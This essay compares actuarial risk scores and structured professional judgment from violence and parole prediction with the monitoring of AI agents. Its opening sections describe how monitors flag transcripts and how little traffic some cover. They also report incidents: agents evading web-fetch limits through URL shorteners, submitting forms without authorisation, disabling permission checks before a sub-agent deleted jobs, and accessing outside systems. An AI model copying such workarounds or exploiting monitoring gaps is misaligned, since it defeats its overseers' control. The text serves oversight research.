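# Actuarial Scores and Structured Judgment for Flagging Early Signs of AI Misbehaviour

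## What is a monitor being asked to predict?

Psychologists and psychiatrists use actuarial scores and structured professional judgment to predict rare harm, such as violence by a patient or a new crime by a released prisoner. A fixed formula calculates an actuarial score from recorded facts, and assessors interpret the score by how often harm followed in past cases with the same score. In structured professional judgment, an assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then judges the overall risk without a formula. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s over whether formulas or experts predict better.

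Companies that develop AI now have a similar problem. Their models work as agents that run code, browse the internet and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and occasionally they do things nobody authorised. Developers watch for this and must decide which cases to flag, including minor ones that may come before something worse.

### What a monitor reads, and what follows a flag

A monitor is any system, automated or human, that reviews what an AI model does in use and flags cases for attention. It works from the transcript of a session, which records the instructions the model received, the reasoning it wrote out, its calls to tools such as a web browser, and its outputs. Typically, one frontier AI agent monitors another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Evidence & Trends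 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitoring model may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A language model prompted to read a transcript and give a verdict or rating is called an LLM judge. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds two sources of evidence: the messages that agents send one another, and a model's internal activations, which are the numbers that pass through its network as it computes. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers.

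What happens after a flag depends on when the monitor runs. In real-time monitoring, as the non-profit Partnership on AI describes it, the system either halts the agent or passes the case to a human. Offline monitoring takes place after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the usual sequence for agents that companies use internally: a monitor flags a transcript, then human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

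Few flags reach researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A second automated stage first removes false positives, leaving about 50 cases a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a 186-page company document. The same account says the monitors covered 25% of one category of high-impact tool calls and 0.2% of a broad category of other internal traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

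### Detection, forecasting and disposition

A flag might indicate any of three things, which people often confuse: that the agent has misbehaved, that it will misbehave before the session ends, or that the model is disposed to worse misbehaviour elsewhere.

Detection concerns behaviour that has already happened, so the evidence is in the transcript and a careful reader can in principle settle the matter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and, in other cases, using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Monitors still miss some cases of this kind. UK AISI checked its monitor for cheating in its own evaluations against examples that staff had found by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

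Forecasting means predicting what an agent will do in the rest of the session. A precursor is a behaviour that tends to come before a more serious one and so may warn of it. Escalation is the move from a minor violation to a serious one. A forecaster who sees a precursor has to estimate how likely escalation is. The transcript so far cannot show whether the agent will escalate, and if someone halts the agent, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Monitors that read a model's reasoning come closest to this task, because a plan may appear in the text before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and laboratories, recommends reading the reasoning for "the intent to misbehave", and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A written plan is still only a precursor, because the agent may drop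 it.

A disposition is a property of the model, not of any one session. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend), distinguishes it from conduct. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks developers to establish separately that a model has no propensity to subvert them and that it never attempted subversion during internal deployment. A model with that propensity might never have attempted subversion because no occasion arose. Much of the evidence about disposition also lies outside the transcript under review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes behind the current models, and an alignment assessment. The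 report's detailed description of monitoring is in an appendix.

An accident at Anthropic caused definite harm but left it unclear whether the AI was disposed to misbehave. An agent on a sensitive computing cluster started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. According to ai.rud.is, the company cannot confirm this because the session ran outside monitoring and left no record.

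Each answer also calls for a different response. A detected violation needs investigation and repair. A forecast of escalation is a reason to stop or restrict one session. A bad disposition affects every session that runs on the same model, so it may be a reason to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Three ways of judging risk

In psychiatric risk assessment, a clinician's main task is to forecast whether a patient will become violent within some period. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014) describe three recognised approaches to risk assessment in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*.

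Unstructured judgment is an expert's overall impression, formed without a set list of factors. Roychowdhury and Adshead point out that the name can mislead, because a clinician may well follow some structure, though it varies between clinicians and even between two patients of the same clinician. The approach is quick, flexible and tailored to the person, and for many years it was the usual way to assess risk. Critics object that its reasoning is hard to inspect, that it lacks reliability, and that clinicians, like other professionals, tend to overlook evidence that does not fit what they already believe.

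An actuarial score is one kind of mechanical rule, which is a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Some mechanical rules use no statistics, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit that depends on a threshold of income and expenses. A mechanical rule is actuarial when its output is based on past frequencies, as an insurer's tables are. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A parole board could look up the reoffending rate for men with scores similar to a new applicant's.

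Structured professional judgment keeps the fixed list of items but drops the formula. The assessor first collects background information, then rates each item as absent, partly present or present, often on a scale from 0 to 2. The HCR-20, a widely known instrument for violence, has historical, clinical and risk-management items. Its designers, like those of similar tools, took the items from research on factors associated with violence, but did not tune them to a single sample. The assessor may add factors specific to the case. The assessor then prepares a formulation, which explains how the factors might combine to produce harm, and scenarios that describe who is at risk, over what period and how severely. The assessor waits until then to rate the risk as low, medium or high and draw up a plan to manage it. Roychowdhury and Adshead consider it harmful practice to tick off the list and skip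 the scenarios and the plan.

### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) set the terms of the debate between formulas and experts, distinguished the kind of data from the way the data are combined, as Recht explains. The data can be of any kind, including interviews, life histories and test results. A formula cannot interview a patient or notice a tone of voice, so a clinician may even be indispensable for making and recording such observations. Meehl's dispute is about the next step, in which someone turns the same information into a prediction, either by applying a rule or by using their own judgment.

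Actual instruments can use judgment in one stage and a formula in the other. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide may include items that a clinician has to rate by judgment, but it is still an actuarial tool because the total score alone determines the stated risk. Structured professional judgment could start from the same ratings, but the assessor would weigh them instead of adding them up. If an assessor adds them up and then departs from the result, that is called an override. The same distinction applies to an AI monitor. An LLM judge may record whether an agent tried to get around a restriction, but the developer must still choose between a formula and an overall verdict to turn such observations into a flag. A comparison of the methods is fair only if both have the same observations, because an expert with better information could win for that reason alone.

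Meehl also limited the question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee will reoffend, and left open-ended questions to clinical skill. He compared methods by their average success over many cases, which some of his contemporaries thought was a mistake. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because the outcome depends on the causes in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide either. Meehl's view was closer to Hill's. He accepted that a clinician might notice something unusual that a formula would miss, but wanted the clinician's guesses counted and checked like any others.

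### Measuring a monitor

Checking a monitor requires some standard measures, which one invented example can define. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and someone later correctly identifies all 100.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

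- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 80 of 170, or 47%.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the 80 caught cases as the numerator. Sensitivity divides them by the 100 actual cases, and it matters to someone who worries about missed cases. Positive predictive value divides them by the 170 flags, and it matters to the reviewer who has to check those flags, more than half of which are false. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for either, because this monitor is right 890 times in 1,000 and one that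 never flagged anything would be right 900 times.

A monitor with a positive predictive value near one half can still do much better than chance when the base rate is low. Roychowdhury and Adshead compare such a value to a coin toss, using a very similar table with 1,000 patients, 100 of them violent, and a tool whose positive predictive value is 50%. But someone who picked patients at random would be right only about 10% of the time, the base rate, so the tool does five times better than chance. The monitor in the table above does 4.7 times better. When the base rate falls, positive predictive value falls too, even if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

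The area under the curve (AUC) applies to monitors that give each transcript a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the AUC can be calculated from the table. The bad transcript is flagged and the harmless one is not in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. The two are tied in another 26%, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. With finer scores, a developer can set the threshold for a flag at many points, and the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each of them. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a high AUC means that the monitor ranks cases well but does not show how many of its flags will be right.

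Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The monitor would be well calibrated on these transcripts if it gave each flagged transcript a 47% chance of being bad and each unflagged one a 2.4% chance, since 20 of the 830 unflagged transcripts were bad. If it gave each flagged transcript a 95% chance instead, it would be badly overconfident, but its sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUC would not change. A monitor that gave every transcript a 10% chance would be calibrated, because 10% is the base rate, but it would not help anyone choose which transcripts to read.

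The column totals are often uncertain for real monitors, because nobody knows the truth about every transcript. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess its own conversations for harmful requests by users. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations the classifier missed. Sampling also reduces how many bad transcripts are flagged. A monitor with 80% sensitivity that reads a random 0.2% of traffic will flag about 16 of every 10,000 bad transcripts. Later filters can discard some of those. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag test cases but not how many of the flagged cases reach a human.

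### Setting the rules before the cases arrive

An actuarial score needs past cases with known outcomes, and AI developers have very few serious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and nothing else as severe. The company already knew about all four. The incidents are not independent, because they all happened in evaluations that the same partner had built. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. A formula fitted to these cases might do little more than identify that partner's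 tests.

Minor violations are easier to find, but Anthropic rates the ones it published in October 2026 as significantly less severe than those incidents. A record of minor violations also cannot by itself show which of them lead to serious ones. Structured professional judgment needs less data, because an assessor can apply a list of factors without knowing any frequencies. But someone has to compile the list first, and in psychiatry the lists came from studies of people who had become violent. A developer with few outcomes to count also has little to check the assessors' judgment against.

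Developers must still choose a threshold for flagging and decide whether a formula or an assessor applies it. To fill the gap in the record, OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take, and count how many their monitors flag. GovAI cautions that these counts are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

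## Do formulas predict better than experts?

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and they predict clearly better in about half of the published comparisons. Researchers have compared the two for almost a century, in cases that include parolees, students, patients and failing businesses.

### Burgess's parole scores

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no comparison of formal and informal prediction earlier than the one Burgess published in 1928, which covered 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Burgess scored each man on 21 equally weighted factors, such as type of offence. A man got one point for each factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than the men as a whole (Schuessler, 1955, *Parole Prediction*). Burgess added the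 points mechanically, but some of the inputs were matters of judgment, including a man's "social type", which might be hobo or gangster (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

Two prison psychiatrists had classed men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. The score runs from 0 to 21, so comparing it with their verdicts requires a cut-off. Recht predicts success for men with at least ten points. Meehl's 1954 book gives different percentages from Recht's, and they match a cut-off of seven points in Burgess's table of results for 1,000 of the men.

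| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off of ten | 86% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off of seven | 76% | 69% |

With a cut-off of ten, the score does at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns. With a cut-off of seven, it does better than both on violations but worse on successes, because it predicts violation only for the 110 men with the worst scores. That cut-off would have identified 76 of the 285 violators, compared with 202 for a cut-off of ten. A formula and an expert can therefore seem to differ in skill when they only use different cut-offs. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) gives this as the likely reason for differences between doctors and formulas in medical diagnosis. The psychiatrists also had the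 advantage of being able to leave difficult cases as uncertain, while the score covered everyone.

The psychiatrists were easy to beat. Predicting success for all 1,000 men would have been right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the score with a cut-off of ten and 75.7% with a cut-off of seven. Schuessler cites a calculation that 22 published parole tables reduced errors by only 16% on average, compared with predicting the most common outcome for everyone. The tables were better at ranking men than at giving yes-or-no answers, since few men had scores that put their risk close to zero or one. Burgess also tested his score on the same men whose records he had used to assign the points. This favours the formula, although Grove and Meehl consider the effect negligible in such a large sample.

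Some critics thought the prison records left out what mattered most, personal knowledge of the man. In 1934 Ferris Laune, an actuary in the Illinois prisons, asked several inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. Researchers later checked the hunches for 110 of those prisoners. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much more accurate than predicting from the overall rate.

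### Meehl's count and the meta-analyses

By 1954, Meehl had found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate, according to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl did not think at the time that they justified a sweeping conclusion.

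One of the studies, by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, along with further test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. For women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, and the equation's had 0.70 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, but with only 73 men, Meehl did not count the difference as significant. The extra information gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

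The gap was much wider in another study, which used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The researcher had assigned the items' weights by judgment. The scale correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some of them highly theoretical, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so the formula did well with the kind of material that clinicians believed only they could interpret.

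Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, came later. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies that had tested both human and mechanical predictions against known outcomes. They counted a study as a win only if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% of predictions correct. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) looked at statistical formulas and mental health practitioners. Recht reports how often each side won:

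| | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it is generally cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is more accurate.

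The stronger evidence is that experts predicted better than the formula in only eight of Grove's 136 studies, and those eight had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. In most of the 136, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. Professional training made no real difference to the result, and experience made little or none.

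### Why formulas win

Experts can observe a case well and still be poor at combining what they observe. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of social workers' case notes rated several fairly complex factors, then predicted how each client would progress. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with progress in a new sample of 47 cases. The readers' own predictions from the same notes were no better than chance, and the readers did not agree with one another.

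Experts do worse partly because their judgments are inconsistent. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinicians who had judged from personality questionnaire results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the questionnaire scores. Although the equations were fitted without the patients' true diagnoses, they generally predicted those diagnoses better than the clinicians whose ratings they modelled. The improvement was small, but Grove and Meehl note that 15 studies had replicated it by 1981.

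A formula that copies a judge's policy can predict better than the judge, because it applies the policy every time. Suppose a judge assesses 100 prisoners, 50 with a previous conviction and 50 without. Thirty of those with a conviction reoffend, as do ten of those without. The judge's policy is to predict reoffending only for prisoners with a previous conviction. A formula that always followed this policy would make 30 + 40 = 70 correct predictions. But in 20 cases the judge is tired or distracted and predicts the opposite. The policy would have been right in about 14 of those cases, so the judge is right in only about six. In the other 80 cases the judge follows the policy and is right in about 56, which makes about 62 correct predictions in total.

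A statistician who sees only the judge's verdicts will notice that the judge predicts reoffending for 40 of the 50 prisoners with a conviction and 10 of the 50 without. The obvious model is "predict reoffending if there is a conviction". This is the judge's policy without the slips, and it is right for 70 of the 100 prisoners.

Random error also makes numerical ratings less accurate. If it accounts for 36% of the variance in a judge's ratings, their correlation with the outcome is √0.64, or 0.8, times what the judge's underlying policy would achieve without that error. For example, if the policy has a correlation of 0.50, the ratings have a correlation of 0.40.

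Experts also give facts the wrong weight. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe parole decisions in Pennsylvania. The seriousness of parolees' new crimes had a correlation of 0.27 with interviewers' ratings and 0.45 with a single recorded fact, past heroin use.

The weights do not have to be precise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defends formulas that weight every factor equally, such as one used to choose a bullet for the Denver police. These formulas do nearly as well as those with weights fitted to data, provided that each factor is counted in the right direction, because related factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two factors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the ideal formula gives one twice the weight of the other. The ideal and equally weighted scores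 then have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank people in almost the same order.

In an early parole study of 1,192 cases in Minnesota, weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.92, and another early study found that 12 of Burgess's factors predicted as well as all 21. Weighted formulas gave the best results in Grove's meta-analysis, and simple sums did somewhat less well. But fitted weights can reflect chance patterns in the sample, so equal weights often work better in new settings. Grove and Meehl say that if the best weights differ considerably between two clinics, an unweighted score will usually do better in each clinic than the other clinic's formula.

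Another reason experts do poorly is that most practitioners never systematically find out which of their predictions were wrong. In an earlier experiment, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each judgment was correct, over 861 trials, but they still did not come close to an equally weighted formula with four variables. Grove and Meehl conclude that feedback, when it works, brings weaker judges closer to the better ones but does not make the better ones more accurate than the formula. The same feedback could also be used to improve the formula, which would then apply the correction every time.

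Clinicians sometimes reply that they are working out what drives a particular person, not doing arithmetic. This approach requires a well-supported theory, access to the variables in the theory and accurate ways of measuring them. Grove and Meehl accept that it could work in astronomy or chemistry, but they argue that no social science meets any of these requirements.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting an expert depart from a formula. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so nobody should trust its prediction. Each such fact may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a sizeable number of cases.

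One of Grove and Meehl's two answers is that a broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because anyone can see the cast and knows that it keeps people at home. When a parole board thinks it has found a special circumstance, it is usually less sure of the fact and much less sure of what follows from it.

The other answer is arithmetical. When a clinician and a formula agree on a case, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their success comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would beat the formula overall. In the studies, they do not, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

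This shows that disagreements as a whole do not improve accuracy, but some of them are just slips, and deliberate departures might still help, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Suppose that the judge in the earlier example also spots five apparent broken legs and is right about four of them. These departures add four correct predictions and lose one, which raises the judge's total from 62 to 65, still below the policy's 70. Someone who followed the policy except in those five cases would get 73. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should depart from a formula only when they have very strong grounds, but say they know of no study that has tested the idea. Later research on overrides gives some evidence of how often people manage this.

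Experts who have more information than a formula may still not predict better. Doctors often know things about a patient that treatment guidelines don't include. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that fully rational doctors should therefore do better than the guidelines. Real doctors may not, because errors in using the extra information can cancel out its value.

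### Lay people against a commercial score

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is a more recent challenge to the view that formulas predict better. Dressel and Farid recruited people without relevant expertise online and gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants predicted who would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score meant to improve on human judgment in American courts. But a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, also matched COMPAS. The result is therefore stronger evidence against paying for an elaborate score than against using formulas.

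The experiment was also easier than real decisions because participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. When they withheld the feedback, or used groups in which reoffending was less common, the score predicted better than the participants. This is probably because feedback teaches people roughly how common reoffending is, and without it they predict reoffending too often.

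Real decision-makers seldom get feedback like that. A parole board waits months or years to learn what happened to the people it released, and it never learns what would have happened to those it kept in prison if they had been released. Similarly, when a monitor halts an AI agent, no one learns what the agent would have done.

### A result that follows from the scoring

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but thinks the contest is "a rigged game". He argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to predict fixed outcomes from fixed data and to judge the predictions by their average success.

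His argument starts with people whose recorded data are identical. Suppose there are 100 such prisoners, and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster who uses only the recorded data cannot tell them apart and has to give them all the same probability, *p*. The Brier score, a common measure of error, takes the difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a prisoner who reoffends and 0 for one who does not, and squares it. The average for the group is:

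0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 0.3, where it equals 0.21. A forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The best forecast is therefore the rate at which the group reoffends. The same reasoning applies to every other group of people with identical data, so the best set of forecasts is a table of each group's reoffending rate.

Other measures lead to other answers, but these also depend only on the rate and the measure. To get as many yes-or-no predictions right as possible, the forecaster should predict that none of the 100 will reoffend. If missing a reoffender is five times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should predict that all of them will, because missing 30 reoffenders would be as bad as 150 false alarms, and predicting that everyone will reoffend produces only 70. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that choosing the measure determines the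 best decision.

The argument is weaker for actual formulas than for the ideal table, which contains the rates for the people being judged. Nobody knows those rates until afterwards, so a formula has to estimate them from earlier cases, and there are rarely enough cases to fill in the table. With 21 yes-or-no factors, more than two million records are possible, and Burgess had 3,000 men. A real formula has to simplify, for instance by adding up points, and an expert might do better than a bad simplification. The argument also covers only experts who have the same data as the formula. In most of the studies the experts had more data and still seldom predicted better, which is a finding about people and does not follow from the choice of measure.

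Recht also objects to treating average success as the only thing that matters. People affected by a decision care about their own case, and doctors or judges may consider benefits that no score records. Grove and Meehl would reply that averages matter even to someone who faces a choice only once. A prisoner forced to play one round of Russian roulette would rather have one live round in the revolver than five. This is a good answer to the claim that statistics have no bearing on individuals, but it doesn't address Recht's point about unrecorded benefits, because the prisoner cares about only one outcome.

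### Where the result applies

Meehl's result holds under fairly specific conditions. Meehl himself specified that there must be a short list of possible outcomes and that predictions are judged by their average success. Someone must also eventually find out which prediction was correct, and new cases must resemble the old ones. The relevant facts must be in a form that a formula can use, though this is less of a restriction than it was in 1954 because, as Recht points out, language models can now process detailed health records.

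The last condition often fails. Illinois drew up a new parole table in 1938, based on 9,000 cases. Among 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had fallen at every level of the score, by about 13% on average. A table for federal prisoners, based on releases in the year to June 1934, became unreliable even sooner. Its orderly pattern had broken down among prisoners released in the following six months. Recht says that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

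Grove and Meehl reply that change misleads clinicians too, because their experience also comes from the past. That is true, but a clinician may hear about a new parole law, while a formula stays the same until someone updates it. In Illinois, statisticians dealt with this by revising the table each year. Men spent five years on parole, but the number of violations in the first year reliably predicted the eventual total, so the statisticians did not have to wait all five years.

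An organisation with no record of outcomes cannot build an actuarial table, but it can use a mechanical rule. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts pool their opinions about which factors matter and turn them into a fixed formula. They expect this formula to do at least as well as the experts' case-by-case judgments, and probably somewhat better. Goldberg's experiment supports this expectation, because his equations improved on the clinicians without using any outcomes. Such a formula can rank cases consistently, but until someone collects outcomes, nobody can say how often harm follows a given score.

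## Does guided expert judgment predict violence as well as a risk score?

Structured professional judgment seems to close most of the gap that Meehl found between formulas and unaided experts. Assessors who use it rank people by risk of violence about as accurately as actuarial scores do, but most of the studies behind this finding have serious weaknesses.

### How the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide works

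The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is one of the actuarial tools clinicians use most. *Prospective Replication of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide in Predicting Violent Recidivism* (Harris, Rice and Cormier, 2002), written by three of the VRAG's developers, describes the tool as estimating the probability that a male offender will be arrested and charged with another violent offence.

The developers studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders at a hospital in Penetanguishene, Canada. Over an average of 6.8 years after discharge, 31% of the men were charged with or convicted of new violent offences. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers chose and weighted items by how well each characteristic separated men with different reoffending rates. A characteristic adds points if men who had it reoffended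 more often than the whole group, and subtracts points if they reoffended less often.

The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a form for assessing newly admitted patients, lists the points for all 12 items. "Offence" here means the one that brought the man into the hospital.

| Item | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | −2 (yes) | +3 (no) |
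| Problems at elementary school | −1 (none) | +5 (severe) |
| Signs of alcohol problems, out of five | −1 (none) | +2 (four or five) |
| Ever married or lived with a partner | −2 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Score for earlier non-violent offences | −2 (zero) | +3 (three or more) |
| Failed on an earlier conditional release | 0 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Age at the offence | −5 (39 or over) | +2 (26 or under) |
| Injury to the victim | −2 (death) | +2 (slight or none) |
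| Any female victim | −1 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Personality disorder | −2 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Schizophrenia | −3 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Score on the Psychopathy Checklist | −3 (under 10) | +12 (35 or more) |

The Psychopathy Checklist is itself a set of 20 ratings of traits such as callousness and manipulativeness. It can change a VRAG total by 15 points, more than any other item, on a scale from −24 to +38.

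Some of the weights look strange. A man who killed his victim gets fewer points than one who caused a slight injury, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the score. The weights come from comparisons between violent offenders at one hospital, so they don't mean that schizophrenia makes a member of the public less dangerous. They also don't depend on any theory of what causes violence.

Consider an invented offender who was 30 when he put another man in hospital (−1 for age, 0 for injury, +1 for no female victim). He grew up with both parents (−2), had moderate problems at school (+2), shows three of the five signs of alcohol problems (+1) and has never lived with a partner (+1). He has several earlier non-violent offences (+3) and once broke the terms of his parole (+3). He has a personality disorder (+3) but not schizophrenia (+1), and scores 24 on the Psychopathy Checklist (0). His total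 is 12. The assessor then looks up how often men with similar totals reoffended:

| Total score | Share of the original sample | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| −22 or less | 1.8% | 0% |
| −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% |
| −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% |
| −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% |
| 0 to 6 | 18.8% | 35% |
| 7 to 13 | 15.5% | 44% |
| 14 to 20 | 12.0% | 55% |
| 21 to 27 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 28 or more | 1.5% | 100% |

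The invented man's estimated risk is 44%, and Tennessee's form puts him in the medium category. If he had scored 25 on the Psychopathy Checklist instead of 24, his total would be four points higher. That would put him in the high category, with an estimated risk of 55%.

The rates at the two ends of the table come from very few people, about 11 men in the lowest band and nine in the highest. When Rossegger and colleagues used the VRAG on 206 offenders in Zurich, only three of the seven men in the top band reoffended violently within seven years.

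Scoring still takes a fair amount of work. A licensed professional has to make the diagnoses, and someone has to decide whether a boy's behaviour at school was a moderate or a severe problem. The 2013 revision requires an interview and takes one to four hours, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*.

Static-99 is a shorter actuarial tool for predicting new sexual offences. Its ten items are all static, which means treatment cannot change them. Assessors score it the same way as the VRAG.

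### How the HCR-20 works

Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, used the third version of the HCR-20, which has:

- ten historical items, including earlier violence, substance use, employment problems and traumatic experiences
- five clinical items about the person's current state, including violent thoughts, instability and lack of insight
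- five risk-management items about the future, including living situation, personal support and ability to cope with stress.

After rating each factor, the assessor considers how relevant it is to this person's violence. The invented offender might have definite problems with both employment and alcohol. If he has only attacked people when drunk, and has done so both while employed and while unemployed, alcohol is highly relevant and unemployment is much less so. The VRAG has no such step, because each item carries the same weight for everyone.

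The formulation, which explains the risk, might be that the man drinks with acquaintances, takes a remark as an insult and lashes out. One scenario could be that he moves in with an old drinking companion after his release and injures him in an argument within a few weeks. Based on these, the management plan might include alcohol treatment, somewhere else to live and a supervisor who watches for signs of drinking.

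The final rating of low, moderate or high does not depend on a total score. Someone with few risk factors could still be rated high, for instance if he had announced a plan to attack a named person.

Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, report critics' objection that assessors combine the information informally between rating the factors and writing the formulation. Meehl's experts did badly at the same task, so there is good reason to check whether a list of factors helps.

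### How accurately the tools rank people

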